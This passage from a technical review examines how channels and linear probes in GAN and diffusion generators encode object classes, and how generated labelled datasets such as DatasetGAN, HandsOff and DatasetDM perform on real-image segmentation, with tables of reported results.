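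ACE = E[s(image with U on)] − E[s(image with U off)]

where s is 1 if the segmentation network finds the class at the altered position and 0 if it doesn't, and E is an average over images and positions. To compare rare classes with common ones, Bau and colleagues divided s by the class's usual frequency. If trees normally cover 20% of positions, 50% with the channels on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.45, or 2.25 after the division.

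It remains to choose U. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 channels out of 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues gave each channel a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to alter it. Switching off multiplies the channel by 1 − α, and switching on replaces its value r with αk + (1 − α)r. Gradient descent then looks for the α that minimizes

−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖

The second term, weighted by λ, favours solutions with few channels. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching channel has α = 1, and ends by keeping the 20 channels with the largest α. The method uses the same 20 channels for every image.

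### Objects that disappear and objects that only shrink

In a conference room generator, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 channels for each of five kinds of object and segmented 1,000 images to see how much was left:

| Object | Effect of switching off its 20 channels |
|---|---|
| People | Most of their pixels disappear |
| Curtains | Most of their pixels disappear |
| Windows | Most of their pixels disappear |
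| Tables | Smaller and sparser, but rarely gone |
| Chairs | Smaller and sparser, but rarely gone |

Switching off progressively more tree channels in a church generator removed more trees but left the buildings in place. The project's website, MIT CSAIL's *GAN Dissection*, names single channels of a church generator that "draw" trees, domes, grass and towers. But Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one channel, so they searched for sets of channels.

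A separate experiment suggests that switching off any 20 channels would not do this kind of damage. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking through one layer for channels that were active on visible blemishes, then switched off the worst 20. On images where these channels were highly active, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the repaired image 72.4% of the time. With 20 random channels off, the distance was 43.17 and the preference 49.9%. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a later summary, gives somewhat different distances but shows the same pattern (52.87 before the change, 32.11 with the worst 20 channels off and 52.27 with 20 random channels off).

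How easily an object can be removed depends on the scene. Windows are easy to remove from conference rooms, but they are as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables are from conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar-looking object such as a painting replaces the window. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional in each kind of scene. Chairs are close to essential in a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

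The fixed limit of 20 channels could also explain why chairs are harder to remove than curtains. If the generator uses 60 channels for chairs and 15 for curtains, switching off 20 will remove the curtains but only some of the chairs, whether or not the room needs chairs. Common objects may well get more channels, so the two explanations are hard to separate. It would help to raise the limit until the chairs disappear and then check whether the image still looks like a room.

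Forcing channels on adds an object only in suitable places. For example, turning on the same 20 door channels adds a door to a church wall but not to the sky or a tree.

### A class can lie between the channels

These results are about individual channels, while a linear probe can weigh all of them together. Here are six pixels with two channels each:

| Pixel | Channel A | Channel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
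| Hair, dark | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hair, medium | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hair, bright | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skin, dark | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Skin, medium | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Skin, bright | 7 | 9 | −2 |

Both channels rise with brightness, and only their difference depends on the class. A probe with weights 1 and −1 separates hair from skin perfectly. The best threshold on A marks five pixels, three of them hair, for an IoU of 0.6. No threshold on B does better than marking every pixel, which scores 0.5. A search through single channels would therefore find no close match for hair in this layer, even though the two channels together distinguish it from skin.

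A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on which directions the channels follow. If an invertible matrix M mixes the channels, replacing the probe's weights T with TM⁻¹ gives exactly the same scores, because TM⁻¹ · Mx = Tx. After such mixing, single channels would usually no longer match objects. The LSE's accuracy therefore doesn't imply that so many channels match objects. These matches make editing easier, since Collins and colleagues could change the eyes by adjusting a few channels' style scales.

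Bau and colleagues showed that certain channels affect the generated image, but this doesn't establish that the LSE's directions do. A probe may give weight to those channels, to others that merely vary with them, or to both.

### Searching for an image that fits an edited mask

Xu and Zheng used the LSE to edit pictures. The user paints over the decoded mask, for example replacing hair with background, and the program searches for a latent code whose image has the new mask. With P for the LSE, G for the generator and Y for the painted mask, the search minimizes

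cross-entropy(P(G(z)), Y) + 0.001‖z − z₀‖² + 0.001‖z‖²

P(G(z)) is shorthand here, because the LSE reads G's feature maps and not the finished picture. The two small penalties keep the code close to its starting point z₀ and to the centre of the latent space. (Xu and Zheng also define a penalty for colour changes outside the edited area. Their appendix seems to have mixed up the formulas for mask editing and colour editing, so it is unclear whether both use it.)

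The search takes 50 steps. In Xu and Zheng's examples, an older method that matches painted colours tended to lighten hair that the user wanted to remove. Searching with a UNet instead of the LSE left some faces almost unchanged, while an LSE trained on eight labels edited them more successfully. Adding hats and glasses lowered the image quality, probably because the generator already draws those badly.

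Their other application, conditional sampling, starts without an image. The program draws 10 random codes for faces, or 100 for bedrooms and churches, keeps the one whose mask is closest to the target and improves it over 50 steps. Xu and Zheng generated ten images for each of 100 target masks, segmented them with a pretrained network and computed the mIoU with the target:

| Guide for the search | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
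|---|---|---|---|
| LSE, 1 labelled image | 37.2 | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| LSE, 16 labelled images | 40.0 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Full segmentation network | 34.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

The full network had an unfair advantage because it also scored the results. It still did worse than the 16-label LSE on faces and bedrooms, and did better only on churches.

The LSE is probably an easier guide to follow, since a probe with sixteen labels is unlikely to segment bedrooms better than the network that supplied those labels. Xu and Zheng make a similar guess about editing, where the UNet makes the search harder because the gradient has to pass through the entire network. The effect of extra labels also supports this explanation. Going from one label to sixteen raised the LSE's segmentation score on faces by almost 15 points but its score here by less than 3, so the quality of the probe's masks was not the main limit.

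For bedrooms and churches, the targets came from the generator's own images. A code with a near-perfect score therefore exists for every target, but the searches ended far from it. The pictures look better than you would expect from the scores, with beds, windows and walls mostly in the right places. Small objects probably account for much of the shortfall.

*EditGAN* (2021) uses the same kind of search for finer edits, such as redrawing the headlight of a car. It builds on a GAN that models images together with their part masks. The user can also reuse the latent code change from one edit as an editing vector, adding it to the codes of other images without a new search.

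Such edits don't show that the generator uses the directions that the probe reads, because the search changes the latent code, and with it every feature in every layer. In the opening example, a search for a code that sets channel B to 0 would also set A to 0. The hair would vanish, and the probe on B would appear to control the hair. The table includes an example with real images, in which the full segmentation network can guide the search even though it isn't part of the generator. This is possible because a guide only has to recognize the right image when the search reaches it.

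### Pasting feature vectors into one layer

Changing one layer directly avoids this problem. In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) copied the complete feature vector from one position in a layer, pasted it elsewhere in the same layer and ran the remaining layers to produce the image. They used StyleGAN2 models of wild animals, churches and breast tissue, and their own GAN for scans of stained tissue.

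One experiment tested what a feature vector represents by pasting it at every position of a 16×16 layer. A vector from an animal's fur filled the picture with fur. A vector from an eye produced one long, stretched eye at the top and fur everywhere else. Pasting the eye vector in small blocks, with the original features left in between, produced a grid of eyes.

Herdt and Maass call a vector tileable, like the one for fur, if the two kinds of picture made from it look alike. To sort vectors automatically, they took one random vector from each of 2,048 images, made both kinds of picture, and used an image classifier's features to compare only the pasted areas.

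When every position in the grid holds the same vector, a 3×3 convolution gives the same result everywhere except at the border, where its window runs off the edge. Any other variation has to come from the noise inputs. An eye needs a boundary with something that isn't an eye, and the vector alone doesn't supply one. The grid's border may have supplied that boundary here, which would explain why the stretched eye appeared at the top.

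Herdt and Maass used the method to paint images with the tissue GAN. They drew a coloured map, assigned a stored vector to each colour and pasted the vectors into a 6×6 layer. The generated tissue followed the map, and changing the noise gave new images with the same layout. Herdt and Maass report that they can paint a structure into any context, whereas Bau and colleagues could add doors only in some contexts. The difference is plausible, because Herdt and Maass replace all the channels at a position, which erases the features of whatever was there. They show example pictures but do not report a success rate.

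The vectors also encode more than the class. Tissue vectors include the colour of the stain, so pasting them can produce an image with two stains, which the trained generator doesn't normally do. In StyleGAN2, the result also depends on the styles of later layers. The experiments show that the features at a position control what appears there, but pasting a vector changes the features along the probe's direction and all other directions at once, so the experiments can't show which part of the vector caused the change.

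### Shifting features along a probe's direction

A direct test would keep the latent code, the styles and the noise fixed and change one layer only. Take a probe for that layer, with weights T⁽ʰ⁾ for hair and T⁽ˢ⁾ for skin, and let d = T⁽ʰ⁾ − T⁽ˢ⁾. At the positions of a bare forehead, replace the feature vector x with x + λd. The lead of hair over skin in the probe's scores becomes

d · (x + λd) = d · x + λ‖d‖²

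With a large enough λ, the probe will predict hair whether or not the generator uses d. Testing whether the generator uses d requires checking that the shift makes the later layers draw hair on the forehead and that a random shift of the same length does not.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers might produce a smear even if they do use the difference between A and B. In the table of six pixels, moving along the probe's direction raises A and lowers B by the same amount, and a large step produces combinations of A and B that never occur in a real image.

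None of the GAN experiments above includes this test. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ran a very similar one on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by a text prompt. They generated images in 15 steps and trained linear probes on the model's self-attention layers, which exchange information between all positions. One set of probes separated the main object from the background, and another estimated depth. They used existing networks to label 246 training images and 371 test images.

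At the last step, the object probes reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.85, where Dice is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their sizes. On a copy of the model with random weights, the best probe reached only 0.30, so most of the object information the probes found came from the model's training.

Chen and colleagues then tried to move the object by changing activations alone:

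1. Shift the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture of 512×512.
2. Stop the model at a chosen layer and adjust the activations by gradient descent until the frozen probe outputs the shifted mask.
3. Let the model continue with the adjusted activations.
4. Do this in the layers of the model's later half, during the first five steps.
5. Segment the finished image and compare its mask with the shifted one.

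The prompt and the starting noise stayed the same. For a linear probe with two classes, the gradient in step 2 always points along d, the difference between the two rows of weights. The optimizer, Adam, rescales each channel's step separately, so the actual change only roughly followed d.

With five shifts for each test image, the median Dice between the new image's mask and the shifted mask was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without any intervention (an IoU of about 0.53, compared with 0.30). The baseline is well above zero because the original object already overlaps its shifted outline. A similar experiment with the depth probes reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. Random changes to the activations might spoil the image, but they would be unlikely to move the object to a place chosen in advance, so the results are good evidence that the later computation uses something close to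 what the probe reads.

The Stable Diffusion result doesn't establish whether the same is true of GANs. Stable Diffusion has self-attention and runs many times for each image, whereas the generators in the earlier sections consist mostly of convolutions and run once. Chen and colleagues found that probes on Stable Diffusion's convolutional layers were generally weaker than those on its self-attention layers. The object probe also has only two classes, so it provides little evidence about classes such as eyebrows or pillows.

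Chen and colleagues also found that interventions in the later steps could no longer move the object effectively, although the probes read its position best at the end. Something similar may happen across the layers of a GAN. The finer grids are enough to segment StyleGAN2's faces well, while the coarser ones mostly determine which objects StyleGAN puts in a room. The layers that give the most detailed mask may therefore come too late to change what the picture contains.

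## Generating labelled datasets and testing them on real images

A probe trained on a handful of hand-drawn masks can label every image its generator produces, giving a training set of any size. An ordinary segmentation network, the student, can then learn from this set, as in Tritrong and colleagues' auto-shot method. Zhang and colleagues designed DatasetGAN specifically for this kind of distillation. With sixteen labelled images of generated cars, their student scored 17 points higher on photographs than the better of two standard methods for using so few labels. However, the score also depends on how realistic the generated images are and on the student's earlier training, so it is an indirect test of the generator's features.

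### How DatasetGAN turns sixteen masks into ten thousand

The method starts with a StyleGAN trained on one kind of object or scene.

1. Generate a few images and have a person label them. Zhang and colleagues used 16 cars, 16 faces, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms.
2. Record the feature vector of every pixel, which has 5,056 numbers.
3. Train ten small classifiers, together called the Style Interpreter, to predict a pixel's label from its vector. Each has three layers and no access to neighbouring pixels.
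4. Generate 10,000 new images. The ten classifiers vote on each pixel, and the class with the most votes becomes its label.
5. Drop the 10% of images on which the classifiers disagree most.
6. Train a DeepLabV3 network on the remaining 9,000 images and masks, starting from weights that it learned by classifying ImageNet photographs.
7. Test this student on real photographs with hand-drawn masks.

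Because the method needs so few masks, one experienced annotator could draw all of them in great detail, with 34 classes for faces and 32 for cars. Labelling a full head took 1,159 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for its outline alone, so the sixteen heads took about five hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate that labelling 10,000 images by hand in such detail would take more than 3,200 hours. DatasetGAN takes nine seconds per image, or 25 hours for all 10,000.

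Each classifier trains on a random sample of pixels that includes at least one from every labelled region, and training ten classifiers evens out the effect of this sampling.

### Dropping images on which the classifiers disagree

StyleGAN sometimes draws a malformed car, and the masks for such images are often wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the discriminator's score did not reliably identify these failures, so they used the disagreement between the ten classifiers instead. They measured it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which *BigDatasetGAN* gives the formula:

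JS = H(average of P₁, …, P_N) − average of H(P₁), …, H(P_N)

Pᵢ contains the class probabilities that classifier i assigns to a pixel. H is the entropy, which is 0 when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. Here are three pixels with two classifiers and two classes, wheel and body:

| Pixel | Wheel probability, first classifier | Wheel probability, second classifier | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | JS |
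|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure it is a wheel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Both undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure of opposite answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average probability for the last pixel is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Each classifier's own entropy is 0.47, and the difference of 0.53 is the disagreement. The second pixel has zero disagreement, even though neither classifier can identify it.

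An image's score is the sum over its pixels, so 1,000 pixels like the last one would add 530. The score does not detect mistakes that all the classifiers share. For example, if none of the sixteen labelled cars has a roof rack, all ten classifiers may confidently label a roof rack as part of the roof.

### Scores on photographs

Zhang and colleagues compared DatasetGAN with two other ways of training the same DeepLabV3 network from the same labelled images. The transfer-learning baseline starts from a network trained for segmentation on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adjusts only its last layer. The semi-supervised baseline also learns from the unlabelled photographs that StyleGAN was trained on. The table gives the mIoU on photographs:

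| Photographs | Classes | Labelled images | Transfer learning | Semi-supervised | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ADE20K) | 12 | 16 | 24.85 | 28.68 | 45.64 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 8 | 16 | 62.83 | 63.36 | 70.01 |
| Faces, detailed | 34 | 16 | 45.77 | 48.17 | 53.46 |
| Birds | 11 | 30 | 21.33 | 25.04 | 36.76 |
| Cats | 16 | 30 | 21.58 | 24.85 | 31.26 |
| Bedrooms | 19 | 40 | 22.52 | 30.15 | 36.83 |

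The semi-supervised baseline is the fairer comparison because it uses the same labels and unlabelled photographs as DatasetGAN. DatasetGAN scores 17 points higher on cars, 12 on birds and 5 to 7 on the rest. The car score comes from 250 photographs, but the scores in each of the last four rows come from only 20, some of which were also used to choose the best version of the student.

The baselines learned from labelled generated images but had to segment photographs, which put them at a disadvantage. With sixteen labelled ADE20K photographs instead, the semi-supervised baseline's score on cars rose to 34.82, still 11 points below DatasetGAN's. DatasetGAN scored 33.92 with just one labelled car image, more than either baseline scored with sixteen generated ones.

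A comparison with full supervision used five coarser car parts:

| Photographs | DatasetGAN, 25 labelled generated images | DeepLabV3, 2,600 labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K cars | 57.71 | 59.41 |
| PASCAL cars | 55.65 | 54.31 |

The 2,600 photographs came from ADE20K, which gives the supervised network an advantage on the first test. Neither network trained on PASCAL cars, and on those DatasetGAN leads by 1.3 points with about a hundredth of the masks. However, DatasetGAN needs a StyleGAN trained on a large collection of unlabelled cars, and the supervised network does not. More masks would probably not have helped DatasetGAN much on this task, since it had already scored 57.77 on the ADE20K cars with sixteen.

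Zhang and colleagues also trained the classifiers to locate keypoints, which are single points on an object. On birds, the student placed 32% of the points correctly by the strictest measure, compared with 13% for transfer learning and 54% for full supervision.

### Dataset size, filtering and the choice of images

The size of the generated dataset matters surprisingly little. On the 12-part cars, without filtering, the mIoU was 43.34 with 3,000 generated images, 44.60 with 10,000 and 45.04 with 20,000. Filtering the 10,000-image dataset also had a small effect. Dropping the most uncertain 10% of images raised the mIoU from 44.60 to 45.64, and dropping 20% gave 45.18. Zhang and colleagues say that filtering plays an important role, but a one-point gain in a single experiment is weak support for that.

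The choice of images to label matters more. The experiments compared random selection with two alternatives. In manual selection, a computer vision expert picks a varied and representative set of generated images. In active learning, the program proposes images on which the current classifiers disagree, leaving out the very worst, and the expert picks the six most realistic.

| Labelled images | Random | Active learning | Manual |
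|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40.06 | 40.88 | 41.19 |
| 13 | 42.44 | 43.49 | 43.61 |
| 19 | 44.41 | 46.82 | 46.74 |

With 19 labels, expert selection scores 2.3 points higher than random selection, a slightly larger gain than random selection gets from its last six labels. The main results use manual selection, so they partly depend on the expert's knowledge of how cars, birds and bedrooms vary.

### Bird legs, wrinkles and a cat's neck

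Zhang and colleagues list bird legs, cat whiskers, cat necks and facial wrinkles as typical failures. Bird legs fail because StyleGAN generates them badly, with most blurred or missing. The annotator complained about having to label them, and the generated masks contain almost no legs, so the student had hardly any examples to learn from.

Missing detail is common in the generated images, as the average number of parts or objects that the annotator could label shows:

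| Images | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 58 | 55 |
| Birds | 13.7 | 17 |
| Cats | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| Bedrooms | 37.8 | 47.8 |

(The real bedrooms also had a higher resolution, which makes small objects easier to label.)

Generated heads have no such shortage, so the segmentation of wrinkles must fail for another reason. Wrinkles and whiskers are very thin, while most of a pixel's feature vector comes from grids too coarse to locate them. Small errors also lower IoU sharply on thin shapes. If the prediction is off by one pixel to the side, the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5, for a line three pixels wide and zero for a line one pixel wide.

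A cat's neck has no visible border with the body, though it is neither thin nor badly drawn. A person has to decide where the neck ends, and two annotators might well disagree. The generator can produce a perfect cat without representing that decision, so a low score for necks is much weaker evidence of a gap in the features than a low score for eyes would be.

### What the student's score shows about the features

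The student learns only from images and masks, not from the generator's features. If StyleGAN generated cars only from the side, the student would fail on cars seen from the front even if the masks were perfect. The student can also do better than its training masks, because random errors in thousands of masks partly cancel out. A high score shows that the masks were mostly right, but a low score could be due to the features, the classifiers, the generated images or the student.

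The student starts from ImageNet weights, which may account for much of its score. They can't explain DatasetGAN's lead over the semi-supervised baseline, because Zhang and colleagues gave that baseline the same starting weights. *BigDatasetGAN* includes figures that show how much such weights can contribute.

That work extends DatasetGAN to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A single annotator outlined the main object in about five BigGAN images per class, skipping images where the object was unrecognizable. In three classes, none of the generated objects was recognizable. The annotator also outlined the main object in about 8,000 real photographs for testing. The network that predicts the masks is larger than the Style Interpreter and combines neighbouring positions through convolutions. There are sixteen copies of it, and disagreement among them can again be used to filter out generated images.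 An ImageNet classifier also removes generated images that it can't classify confidently.

The table gives the mIoU on photographs, averaged over seven tasks that range from outlining dogs to telling 992 classes apart. MoCo-v3 is a contrastive learning method.

| Student's starting weights | 5,000 hand-labelled BigGAN images | 100,000 automatically labelled BigGAN images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.9 | – |
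| ImageNet classification | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | 52.5 | 60.5 |

The ImageNet weights add almost 33 points to the score, and the generated dataset adds only about 3 more. With MoCo-v3 weights, the generated dataset adds 8 points. Most of the 59.0 comes from the student's pretraining.

The scores also provide little evidence that BigGAN's features distinguish between classes. BigGAN takes the class as an input, so the class of each image, such as boat or chair, is known before the image is generated. The masks only separate the object from its background, and the program adds the class name afterwards.

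*BigDatasetGAN* reused the same 5,000 masks for VQGAN, a much larger generator that pairs a transformer with an adversarially trained image decoder. The masks could be reused because VQGAN's encoder can reproduce BigGAN's images closely enough for them to fit. The dataset generated with VQGAN raised the average with MoCo-v3 weights to 62.7, but each image took about 15 seconds to generate, compared with 0.1 seconds for BigGAN.

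Training on generated masks can also prepare a network for other tasks. For chest X-rays, a network pretrained with BigGAN's dataset reached an mIoU of 67.6 with 1% of the available labels, while contrastive pretraining alone gave 48.8. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet's photographs of everyday things, so the gain probably comes from practice at separating objects from backgrounds, not from anything BigGAN learned about lungs. On everyday photographs, the gain was only half a point on PASCAL and zero on the street scenes of Cityscapes.

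### Using existing masks of real photographs

DatasetGAN needs new annotations for every generator, even when thousands of labelled photographs already exist. *HandsOff* (Xu, Vasileva and colleagues, 2022) uses those photographs instead. It applies GAN inversion to up to 50 of them, pairs the features of each reconstruction with the photograph's original mask, and trains ten classifiers as in DatasetGAN. The classifiers then label newly generated images to train a student model.

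To make the reconstructions fit the masks, HandsOff starts with an encoder's estimate of the latent code and refines it by gradient descent. On cars, the student's mIoU was 57.4 without refinement and 66.8 after 300 steps. The generator's weights stay fixed, since changing them to reproduce one photograph could spoil the new images it generates.

The table gives the student's mIoU on photographs. Transfer learning here adjusts only the final classifier of a network with ImageNet weights.

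| Photographs | Classes | Transfer learning, 16 labels | HandsOff, 16 labels | Transfer learning, 50 labels | HandsOff, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 8 | 45.8 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Cars | 10 | 32.3 | 62.2 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
| Clothed people | 8 | 51.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 68.4 |
| Clothed people | 10 | 45.6 | 49.9 | 55.6 | 55.7 |
| Street scenes | 8 | 49.5 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 60.5 |

In the same test on faces, DatasetGAN scored 70.1 with 16 labels, 8 points less than HandsOff. HandsOff's labels came from the same collection as the test masks, so its student could learn where those annotators draw the edge of a nose or an eyebrow. DatasetGAN's annotator may have drawn these edges differently. HandsOff also uses StyleGAN2, so the 8-point difference doesn't measure only the benefit of labelling photographs.

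The large lead over transfer learning on faces depends partly on how well researchers set up the baseline. Transfer learning with sixteen labels scored 62.8 on eight face classes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but 45.8 in HandsOff's, and 49.0 when HandsOff's version also had COCO pretraining.

HandsOff's advantage disappears for clothed people with ten classes and 50 labels. Its street-scene result is weaker than it looks in the table, because the student also trained on the labelled photographs at the end. Without this step, the student scored 54.9 with 50 labels, while transfer learning scored 57.5. Street scenes contain many objects in varied arrangements, and the generator seems to have produced them less well than faces.

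Several of DatasetGAN's design choices made little difference. Three classifiers did about as well as ten, and the student's score on cars hardly depended on how many uncertain images the filter removed. Eight combinations of classifier layer sizes, including DatasetGAN's own, scored between 77.4 and 78.6 on faces.

How well the classifiers segmented rare parts depended heavily on which photographs were labelled. Fewer than 5% of the portraits include a hat or glasses. When Xu, Vasileva and colleagues replaced some of the 50 labelled portraits with ones that contained the rare part, the IoU rose by up to 40 points for glasses and 20 for hats. Results for the other classes didn't get worse until about 70% of the labelled portraits contained the part, after which the classifiers began to mark hats and glasses that weren't there. Earlier few-label experiments therefore failed on rare parts at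 least partly because they had too few examples. Xu, Vasileva and colleagues switched off the uncertainty filter for these tests because it would have tended to remove images with rare parts.

### Chest scans and the gap between generated and real images

*Application of DatasetGAN in medical imaging* tested the method on CT scans of the chest. A StyleGAN2 learned from 2,377 scan slices, and people outlined the heart, aorta, windpipe and both lungs in 30 generated ones. The study then trained the same segmentation network on either 500 generated or 500 real slices, and tested both versions on generated and real slices:

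| Training slices | mIoU on generated slices | mIoU on real slices |
|---|---|---|
| 500 generated | 77.0 | 55.1 |
| 500 real | 45.9 | 79.9 |
| 495 generated, 5 real | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| 490 generated, 10 real | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| 470 generated, 30 real | 77.0 | 78.0 |

Each network scores more than 20 points lower on the other kind of slice. The classifiers seem to have supplied the masks for the generated test slices, so the 77.0 may partly reflect shared mistakes, but the drop in both directions suggests that the generated scans differ noticeably from real ones. This is plausible because the training set was small, and De Mitri and colleagues say that the quality of GAN images deteriorates rapidly when training data is limited.

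Better masks also helped. Training the classifiers on 100 labelled slices instead of 30 raised the score on real slices from 55.1 to 66.3. Removing every visibly faulty generated slice by hand raised the score by less than 2 points.

Replacing ten of the 500 generated slices with real ones added 20 points. This doesn't show that combining real and generated slices helped, because the ten real slices might have done well on their own, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on them. The paper concludes that DatasetGAN can provide reliable segmented images to support clinical practice, but a score 25 points below that of real training data doesn't justify this conclusion.

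### From GANs to diffusion models

The clearest comparison between GANs and diffusion models for this purpose comes from Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*. They kept DatasetGAN's procedure and replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, a version they call DatasetDDPM. The pixel features come from inside the network that removes the noise. Annotators labelled equal numbers of images from each generator, and the students had to segment real photographs:

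| Photographs | Classes | Labelled generated images | DatasetGAN | DatasetDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 28 | 40 | 31.3 | 47.9 |
| Cats | 15 | 30 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Horses | 21 | 30 | 45.4 | 60.8 |
| Faces | 34 | 20 | 57.0 | 56.0 |

The diffusion model is ahead by 11 to 17 points everywhere except on faces, where the two are about equal. Faces are also what GANs generate most convincingly. Changing the generator changes both the quality of the features and the quality of the images, so the results don't separate the two effects.

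Diffusion models also reduce the need to generate a dataset. A GAN has to reconstruct a photograph before a probe can segment it, but a diffusion model can take the photograph itself as input, with some noise added. Baranchuk and colleagues trained classifiers on the features of labelled photographs, without a generated dataset or a student, and scored 1.5 to 6 points higher than DatasetDDPM. *Label-efficient multi-organ segmentation with a diffusion model* (2024) credits Baranchuk and colleagues' work with showing that diffusion models can replace GANs as feature extractors.

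Generated datasets are still useful for training ordinary segmentation networks. In *DatasetDM*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built them with Stable Diffusion. They trained a decoder on about 100 labelled photographs. Its inputs are Stable Diffusion's feature maps and its cross-attention maps, which link words in the prompt to places in the image. GPT-4 then writes varied prompts, Stable Diffusion generates the images, and the decoder labels them. One model can thus cover many kinds of scene, whereas DatasetGAN needs a separate StyleGAN for each. However, the decoder is a sizeable transformer, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how simply the features encode classes than a linear probe's would be.

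The table gives the mIoU of the larger of their two students. PASCAL has 20 object classes, and the Cityscapes test uses 19.

| Training data | PASCAL, 100 labelled photographs | Cityscapes, 9 labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | 65.2 | 41.1 |
| About 40,000 generated images only | 73.7 | 37.3 |
| Both | 78.5 | 47.4 |

On Cityscapes, training on tens of thousands of generated street scenes gave worse results than training on nine real ones, though training on both worked better than either alone. A better generator has evidently not closed the gap between generated and real images seen in the chest scans.

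Wu and colleagues also compare their method with HandsOff on Cityscapes with eight classes. They report a score of 77.5 using nine labelled photographs, compared with 60.4 for HandsOff using fifty. The gap is almost no evidence about how GANs compare with diffusion models, because the two methods train different student networks. Wu and colleagues' student scored 71.5 when trained on the nine photographs without any generated images.

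By 2023, Wu and colleagues were already writing of "the era of GANs" as past. Baranchuk and colleagues' comparison is the main evidence for preferring diffusion models on varied scenes, but on faces the evidence shows no clear advantage for them in generating labelled data. These works date from 2021 to 2024, so they show a shift in research but not how far diffusion models have displaced GANs by 2026. With either kind of generator, generated images help most when labels are scarce. When Wu and colleagues used all 10,600 labelled PASCAL photographs, adding 40,000 generated images raised the mIoU only from 84.3 to 85.4.

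## Comparison with classifiers, self-supervised networks and diffusion models

Training a GAN might not be a particularly good way to get features for segmenting images. Other image networks also have feature maps, which researchers can stack into per-pixel vectors and probe in the same way. In the closest comparisons, both from 2021, contrastive networks and diffusion models did about as well as GANs on portraits. They did much better on bedrooms and horses, though part of that gap comes from the difficulty of using GAN features on photographs.

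### What different kinds of training preserve

An image classifier turns pixels into a single label, such as "kitchen". Its training loss depends only on that label, so the network can drop anything that doesn't help to predict it, such as the oven's position and colour. Many classifiers average their last feature map over all positions before predicting a label. If a channel on a 2×2 grid has the value 4 in the cell that contains a wheel and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1 wherever the wheel is, so the label can't depend on its position.

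In a generator, the same four numbers would be an intermediate step towards a picture. If the later layers use this channel to draw wheels, moving the 4 to another corner moves the wheel. The discriminator receives every pixel, so a generator that lost information about where objects belong would produce images that look fake.

A classifier's early layers preserve exact location best, but class is clearest in its late layers, which is why Hariharan and colleagues combined layers. A generator's finer layers seem to inherit the class from the coarser ones, since Xu and colleagues could segment StyleGAN2's faces using only grids of 64×64 and above. Generators should therefore have an advantage over classifiers, especially on small parts that no label depends on.

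### Single channels in a classifier and a GAN

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for channels that match kinds of object in both a classifier and a GAN generator. The classifier was a VGG-16 trained to sort 1.8 million photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the generator was a PGGAN trained on 2.2 million photographs of kitchens. Each channel's score was its IoU with the best-matching class, as in Bau and colleagues' *GAN Dissection*.

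This time, each channel marked the 1% of positions where its values were highest, and an IoU above 0.04 counted as a match. This is stricter than the 2018 rule, because a channel that marked a random 1% of pixels would score no more than about 0.01 with any class. The table gives results for the classifier layer with the most matches to whole objects and the generator layer with the most matches to objects and parts. Both layers have 512 channels.

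| | Scene classifier | Kitchen generator |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last of 13 convolutional layers, 14×14 | 5th of 15, 16×16 |
| Objects | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 6 |

(The paper counts classes for the classifier and appears to count channels for the generator, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.)

Neither the classifier nor the generator was trained with object labels. The classifier's categories are places such as runways and hangars, but it has a channel for airplanes. A threshold on this channel alone distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The scene labels may have helped, since recognizing airplanes helps to identify a runway. The generator was trained without any labels and still developed channels for ovens, chairs and windows.

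The generator matches more parts than objects, while the classifier does the reverse. This fits the idea that a generator needs to represent parts to draw them in the right places. But kitchens contain far fewer kinds of object than 365 kinds of scene, which leaves more channels for the parts of each object. The two networks also differ in design and training photographs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

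Bau and colleagues also switched off channels in both the classifier and the generator. For each kind of scene, they removed the 20 channels that mattered most to the classifier. Its accuracy at telling that scene from the others fell to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 channels lowered it by only 3.6 points. In a PGGAN trained on churches, switching off the 20 channels that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The effect may be weaker in the generator because they chose its channels by IoU rather than by their effect, as they did in the classifier.

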